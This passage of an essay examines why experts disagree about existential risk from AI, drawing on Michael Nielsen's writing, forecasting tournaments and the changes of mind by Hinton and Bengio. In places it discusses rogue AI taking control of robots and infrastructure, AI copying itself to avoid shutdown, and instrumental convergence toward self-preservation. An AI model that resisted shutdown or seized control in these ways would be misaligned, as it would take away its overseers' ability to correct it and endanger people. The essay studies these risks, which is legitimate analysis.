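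Nielsen thinks these hunches come largely from people's training. Physicists and chemists spend thousands of hours learning how simple rules produce astonishing effects, such as superconductivity and nuclear chain reactions, so they expect more surprises. He suspects that many economists are unmoved by xrisk because they have little feeling for how much undiscovered power matter holds, just as physicists often have poor intuitions about scarcity. He also warns that many of the firmest believers in xrisk have no relevant scientific training and take their intuitions from science fiction.

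Training can mislead scientists too. During the Second World War, William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." His knowledge of ordinary explosives gave him no reason to expect that two inert lumps of metal could destroy a city.

Not long before the 2025 talk, Nielsen discussed the question at length by email with an acquaintance he respects enormously. Nielsen thought the Vulnerable World Hypothesis was likely true, and his acquaintance thought it extremely unlikely. Neither could prove their view, and Nielsen attributes the disagreement to their different expertise and experience. He expects the matter to be settled when ASI arrives, and he hopes he turns out to be wrong.

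Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have much the same expertise and still disagree about extinction. In *Notes on deep atheism*, Nielsen (2025) considers a more basic difference in how far people trust the universe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" to mean a fundamental distrust of the universe, beyond not believing in God. One of his examples of trust is Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears for several years and said that he would not die at their claws. A bear eventually killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith's model of a deep atheist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to take existential risk from AI seriously.

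Nielsen calls himself an "optimistic cosmist". He thinks the universe looks indifferent or even hostile, but marvels that small creatures can understand it and build safe places for themselves, with immune systems, courts and enough food for billions of people. The Vulnerable World Hypothesis threatens this outlook because the same understanding might eventually destroy those places. In a footnote to the 2025 talk, he suggests that people who reject deep atheism often tacitly assume that the nature of reality makes it impossible to find a recipe for ruin.

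The historical record gives sceptics a better reason for trust. Nielsen himself points out in the 2024 essay that technology has given individuals more and more power over the past four centuries, while violence between people has fallen and life has become safer. Someone as distrustful of the universe as Yudkowsky could still give that record some weight.

### The proof people want before they worry

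Two people can also agree on the odds but disagree about what to do. If both put the danger at 5 per cent, one may think that is far too high for something that could kill everyone, and the other may refuse to act on a figure based on guesswork. Nielsen ends the 2025 talk by attributing much of the disagreement to such differences. Some people want direct proof of catastrophe before they worry, while others, including him, will act on simple models and rules of thumb.

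He compares this with the early science of climate change. At the start of the twentieth century, Svante Arrhenius thought extra carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, while Knut Ångström thought it would make little difference because the gas already absorbed nearly all the heat it could. Both were leading scientists, but each relied on a very simple model. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and a consensus followed in the 1980s and 1990s.

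The comparison with climate science explains how good scientists can disagree for decades without anyone being foolish, but it gives less reason for optimism about how the argument over ASI might end. Climate scientists could measure the air and improve their models as the planet slowly warmed, whereas nobody can yet measure an ASI. Nielsen adds that an ASI might do something decisive that no human model could predict.

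### Danger without a recipe

One reader of the 2025 talk objected that a rogue AI might not need any new technology to kill everyone. AI systems could gain control of ordinary robots and more and more infrastructure, then act together to cut off what people need to live. Someone who thinks recipes for ruin are impossible could still fear this. Someone who put the danger from recipes at 0.6 per cent and this separate danger at 10 per cent would have a total of about 10.5 per cent, nearly all of it from loss of control.

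Nielsen answers that a rogue ASI is itself a recipe for ruin. He admits in the postscript that this is a simplification, because the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive to build, though he expects cheap ones to follow. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since one expensive ASI might be enough to cause ruin. The objection fits Bostrom's hypothesis, which sets no limit on cost, better than Nielsen's. It also means that hunches about cheap technologies can't fully explain the views of people like Hinton, whose main fear is that machines will take control.

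### Whether society can keep up

Those hunches don't explain every sceptic's view either. LeCun was making a point about speed when he argued in October that no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also put speed at the centre of the dispute in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They chart views about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They write that many AI chief executives expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and his co-authors also consider AI transformative, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They favour many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

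Nielsen would agree with much of this, since he also thinks that alignment is only part of the job and that institutions change slowly. Slow institutions give people time to adapt by delaying the spread of AI through society, but they also delay new defences. Someone with a cheap recipe for ruin would not have to wait for any institution to change. The bottlenecks would still help if they slowed the search for such recipes, for instance because the search needed laboratories and long experiments.

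Nielsen's four hopes leave out the hope that society could defend itself, because his idea of a recipe already takes defences into account. He accepts that a germ may be deadly to one population and harmless to another that is immune, and that it matters whether a missile shield arrives before or after the missiles. Whether a recipe exists therefore depends on more than physics, though the oracle made it seem a question about physics alone, and people who disagree about institutions will also disagree about whether one exists.

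By 2026 Nielsen preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous suffering but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's survival by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks that in 2026 bioengineering plausibly lets much smaller groups cause world-changing destruction. Asking how vulnerable the world is is better because the answer can change as institutions improve, and because a sceptic can answer without first ruling out every possible recipe for catastrophe.

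It also makes the speed of change more important. Nielsen explores this in a note of November 2026, with a thought experiment in which a century's technological problems all arrive in 1901. On 29 November the blogger nescio13 (2026) replied, in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, that global society did manage several of the real problems at the same time despite its political conflicts, helped by a few superpowers that respected science and could tell other countries what to do. The blogger shares most of Nielsen's fears, and doubts that today's American leaders are up to the task, but thinks people can handle several such dangers at once given enough time and good leadership.

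In Nielsen's thought experiment, technology moves a hundred times faster, which leaves less time to respond to it. If a treaty still takes ten years to negotiate, technology will advance by a thousand years at the old pace before anyone signs it. Nielsen assumes this speed-up rather than arguing for it, and he also assumes that defences don't speed up to match. ASI might well help with defence, but even if it cut the negotiations to one year, technology would still advance by a century at the old pace before they ended.

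## How far argument and evidence change minds

Institutions can respond to a danger only once enough people believe in it. Nielsen's remaining persuasion paradox, which he sets out in the 2023 notes, is that any sufficiently strong argument for xrisk will probably change what people do, and so avert the catastrophe it predicts.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

His first example is hypothetical. If someone around 1940 had publicised a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build and use them. The second is climate change. As scientists came to understand it better, people began to change how they produced energy. When Nielsen was writing, renewable energy use was growing by about 15 per cent a year and fossil fuel use by a few per cent at most. He attributes the shift only partly to fear of climate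 change.

A warning of the form "if we build this, it will kill us" is still true if people heed it and build nothing. A forecast is harder to get right, because the forecaster has to allow for how people will react to it. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent if nobody acts and 5 per cent if people do, and that people act only on a published forecast of at least 20 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent leads people to act, which cuts the risk to 5 per cent, while a forecast of 5 per cent leads to no action, so the risk stays at 50 per cent. No forecast can be correct in this case. A correct forecast is possible if people react gradually. For example, if every ten points in the forecast prompt enough action to take five points off the risk, a forecast of about 33 per cent is correct. Either way, a forecast that ignores people's reactions will mislead, which supports Nielsen's objection to a single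 "probability of doom".

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm afterwards. In the 2025 talk, Nielsen says that many people dismiss existential risk because it reminds them of earlier panics, such as the one over the Y2K bug, a flaw in how old software stored dates. But the hole in the ozone layer also never became a global disaster, mainly because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible. Someone who counts every disaster that never came as a bad prediction will trust warnings too little. But anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning worked, so we need separate evidence that people's response prevented the disaster.

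### Believing in the danger and building anyway

In his November 2026 note, Nielsen addresses people at the labs who believe in the danger. They seem to contradict the paradox, since they build AI anyway, even though few people are better placed to avert the danger by stopping.

People who warn about AI's dangers but still build it usually argue that someone else would build it anyway. Nielsen quotes Amodei: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Amodei has also argued that holding back could leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Someone who accepts these premises can fully believe the warning and still work at a lab.

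The labs' estimate of 80 million lives saved assumes that they lower the risk, which Nielsen doubts. If a developer can cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent only by reaching ASI first, and has a one-in-five chance of doing so, it saves 16 million lives in expectation. But if its entry also speeds up the race and adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk, that adds 24 million expected deaths. Two people who agree that the risk is 10 per cent can therefore disagree about whether to join the race. As part of his evidence against the labs, Nielsen notes that Anthropic said in 2023 that it had held back research to avoid speeding up AI capabilities, then launched Claude 3 as "leading the frontier of general intelligence".

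The people at the labs also don't have the "sufficiently strong" argument that Nielsen's paradox requires. An argument for a 10 per cent chance of disaster is much weaker than a proof that the atmosphere will burn. A government that believed such a proof would have had no use for the bomb, even if its enemies were building one. An AI company can expect large profits long before any catastrophe, and may think that its own restraint would achieve little.

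Belief in the danger has changed what many of these people ask for. In September, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they can't safely slow on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement by about 1,337 employees of the major Western labs, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A few people have acted alone, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September that he was leaving Anthropic.

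Critics think the labs' leaders ask for too little. *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, from the AI news site Transformer, points out that Amodei expects "powerful AI" in a year or two but wants to start with transparency laws, which would gather evidence for stricter rules later. He worries that laws written too early may be mere "safety theater". That worry is reasonable, but his timetable leaves little time for a second round of laws. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, suspects that the leaders are sincere. He guesses that they are influenced by a Silicon Valley ideology of technological salvation, in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. If he is right, a stronger warning might only convince them how important their work is.

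Physicists who understood the atomic bomb also disagreed about whether to work on it. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen names two of them among his heroes. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after it became clear that the Nazis were no longer pursuing a bomb, though he knew leaving would not stop the Allies. John Wheeler, whose brother was killed in Italy in 1944, regretted only that the bomb had not come sooner. Nielsen believes Rotblat was right but isn't completely certain. He admits he is still tempted to work on ASI, because it would be fun and lucrative and might be the only way to help create a good future.

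### Friends, money and sincere belief

Changing someone's belief about the danger from AI is hard, and in 2023 Nielsen thought that friends were more likely to do it than evidence. He also thought that many people were choosing a side on "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest". This was not entirely a criticism, because he thought that choosing this way was often a sensible response to weak arguments.

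Adopting friends' views about AI risk can be sensible, because few people know enough about biology, computer security and machine learning to judge the whole case themselves. But friends' agreement is good evidence only if they reached their views independently. If twenty friends all trust the same blogger, their agreement adds little to the evidence of the blogger's own opinion.

By 2025 Nielsen had changed his emphasis and attributed the disagreement mainly to sincere differences in underlying assumptions. He often heard that worried people want publicity or jobs at safety charities, and that sceptics want to get rich from AI, but he called these explanations "too glib". A co-founder of an AI company had told him, more or less, that Hinton was a doomer because it made him rich and famous on the speaking circuit. Nielsen asked why Hinton would give up tens or hundreds of millions of dollars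 in equity to earn hundreds of thousands from speaking. He listed Bengio and several others who he believed had also made large financial sacrifices.

These sacrifices are good evidence that the worried people are sincere, though not that they are right. Nielsen's defence of the sceptics is weaker. He says they have a far greater interest in staying alive than in money and power. But one engineer's change of mind would hardly affect whether humanity survives, and the engineer might lose a very good job over it. So self-interest can favour a comforting belief even in someone who very much wants to live.

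At the end of the same talk, Nielsen gives incentives a large role after all. He expects AI to bring wonderful things in the near future, so the people who worry will keep seeming wrong. Joining the optimists feels good and pays well, and people easily confuse power and glamour with being right. In the postscript, he says alignment researchers can earn enormous sums for enjoyable technical work that many of their friends consider vital. He believes AI companies use insightful but partial truths to "manufacture" the belief that alignment comes first.

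He also mentions selection, which can produce this result without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers think alignment is the main problem. If 20 per cent of that half take jobs at the labs, but only 2 per cent of the others do, the labs end up with 100 people who hold the belief and 10 who don't. Selection best reconciles what Nielsen wrote in 2023 with what he wrote in 2025, because people can form their beliefs honestly while money determines which beliefs are concentrated in the most powerful institutions.

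Nielsen suspects that people who join AI labs may stop listening to outsiders. He draws a comparison with officials who gain access to secrets, as described by Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg observed that these officials at first feel foolish for not having known the secrets. Then they think everyone without access is a fool, and eventually they can't learn from such people at all.

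Amodei blames some of the people worried about AI for hardening the division. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks a backlash was inevitable, and that by 2025 and 2026 enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions. Amodei sells AI, so he has an interest in which warnings sound sensible. Still, if he is right, a frightening warning can make people less willing to act, which is the opposite of what the second paradox predicts.

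### What happened when forecasters argued

Nielsen bases his claim that few people change their minds on his own conversations. Researchers had already begun to test a similar claim. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They completed four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to predict well and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

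The experts and superforecasters in the tournament did not persuade each other much. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives the median forecasts of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. These figures are dated, because the tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, but they show that people can argue for months, with good reason to be persuasive, and still differ by a factor of eight.

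Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares short-term forecasts with outcomes on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Across all subjects, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Language models scored much higher than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. According to the Longterm Wiki, experts gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the AI advances that then happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7 per cent.

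That is a reason to trust superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress, though scores on different tests tend to rise together, so they may have made one large mistake rather than several. It is much less of a reason to doubt them on extinction, since two people can expect the same test scores and disagree completely about what a superhuman system would do.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute then looked for the causes of the disagreement. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating online and in video calls. Both groups forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe", which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

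| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

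The worried group's forecast fell by five points, but many participants gave reasons that had nothing to do with the debate. Of the six worried people who lowered their forecasts, three said that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. These three thought catastrophe less likely because other people had started to worry about it, which is a small, real example of the second paradox.

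The sceptics expected very capable AI this century, so the groups disagreed mostly about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues found that they differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. These findings fit Nielsen's view that the disagreement starts from sincere differences in assumptions.

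The groups' long-term forecasts are much closer, at 30 and 40 per cent, but they include a halving of the population and widespread misery as well as extinction. The researchers changed both the period and the list of disasters, so we can't tell how much each change narrowed the gap.

### Evidence and friends as cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what could change people's minds by 2030. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would show that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a demonstration would sway them more than theory, and the worried group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. But for a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

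One illustration shows how far a good piece of evidence might move a person's forecast. A worried person who starts at 25 per cent sees a one-in-five chance of a result that would lower their forecast to 6.2 per cent. Otherwise it rises to 29.7 per cent. A sceptic who starts at 1 per cent sees a one-in-five chance of a result that would raise theirs to about 3.4 per cent. Otherwise it falls to 0.4 per cent. If both results arrived, the two people would nearly agree, but that would happen only one time in 25 if the results were independent. The two groups usually cared about different questions. The worried group's best questions tended to concern alignment, while the sceptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

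The sceptics' interest in lethal technologies supports Nielsen's claim that beliefs about recipes for ruin matter. His claim about friends also has some support, because one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think participants would mostly treat such a shift as a sign of surprising new information, rather than simply conform. If so, a trusted friend's change of mind is a form of evidence, and the influence of friends is hard to separate from the influence of evidence.

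The study had only twenty-two participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly. The organisers found the worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and through the effective altruism movement, so many of them may have shared friends and reading. The study shows that able people can argue patiently for weeks and barely change their views, but it doesn't show how often AI researchers in general change theirs.

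### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Sceptics may not have heard the best arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field reported in 2025 on a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two broad camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they can't. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

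This explanation is more hopeful than Nielsen's, since teaching people an argument is easier than changing their friends. It also fits his complaint in the 2025 talk that many sceptics have never seriously tried to understand the arguments they dismiss. But people may read about AI safety because they already worry about AI. And an expert who doesn't know the jargon may still have thought carefully about how machines could seek power.

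Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against Field's explanation that sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments. Their sceptics worked on the subject for a median of 80 hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well, yet their median forecast barely changed. Most of them were not AI researchers, so Field could still be right about some of the people he surveyed. A fair test would be to teach the arguments to a random half of a group of AI researchers and compare the two halves some months later.

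A single survey cannot show whether anyone has changed their mind. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and it asks them new questions roughly every month. Following the same people can separate real changes of mind from changes in who answers. It is harder to tell whether the people who signed statements or resigned in 2026 changed their minds, because some may have been worried all along and only now be speaking up.

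### People who changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio are the best-known counterexamples to Nielsen's claim. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. He had also come to think that digital minds have a great advantage over biological ones, because many copies of a system can share what each has learned.

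Bengio has written that he had known about the arguments for years without taking them very seriously. ChatGPT convinced him that human-level AI might come much sooner than he had expected, and he began to worry about the future of his children and grandson. He has also described how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work may be dangerous.

Both men changed their minds after seeing what new systems could do, so evidence can matter a great deal. But that evidence was about how soon powerful AI would arrive and didn't show that it would kill anyone. LeCun saw the same systems and remained unworried. Bengio's account also suggests that evidence alone may not change a belief that someone has reasons to keep, and that feelings may be needed too.

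Such conversions don't necessarily persuade other people. In *Fool's Expertise* (September 2026), the software engineer Bryan Cantrill argued that Hinton's warnings go far beyond his expertise. Cantrill recalls that in 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, and thinks Hinton got this wrong because he didn't know what radiologists do besides interpret images. Cantrill's argument is a fair reason not to believe Hinton on his authority alone. But it doesn't address Hinton's reasons, and a sceptic could equally use it against LeCun's confidence that extinction won't happen.

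Nielsen is another counterexample. When he wrote his textbook, he expected AI to bring challenges but thought people would probably deal with them as they arose. He now sees a significant risk of catastrophe, and says his views changed because AI advanced much faster than he had expected, leaving too little time to respond. The influence of friends doesn't easily explain the change, since he knew people who were building these systems and moved away from their work. But he had worried about superintelligence since his teens, so the evidence strengthened a fear he already had.
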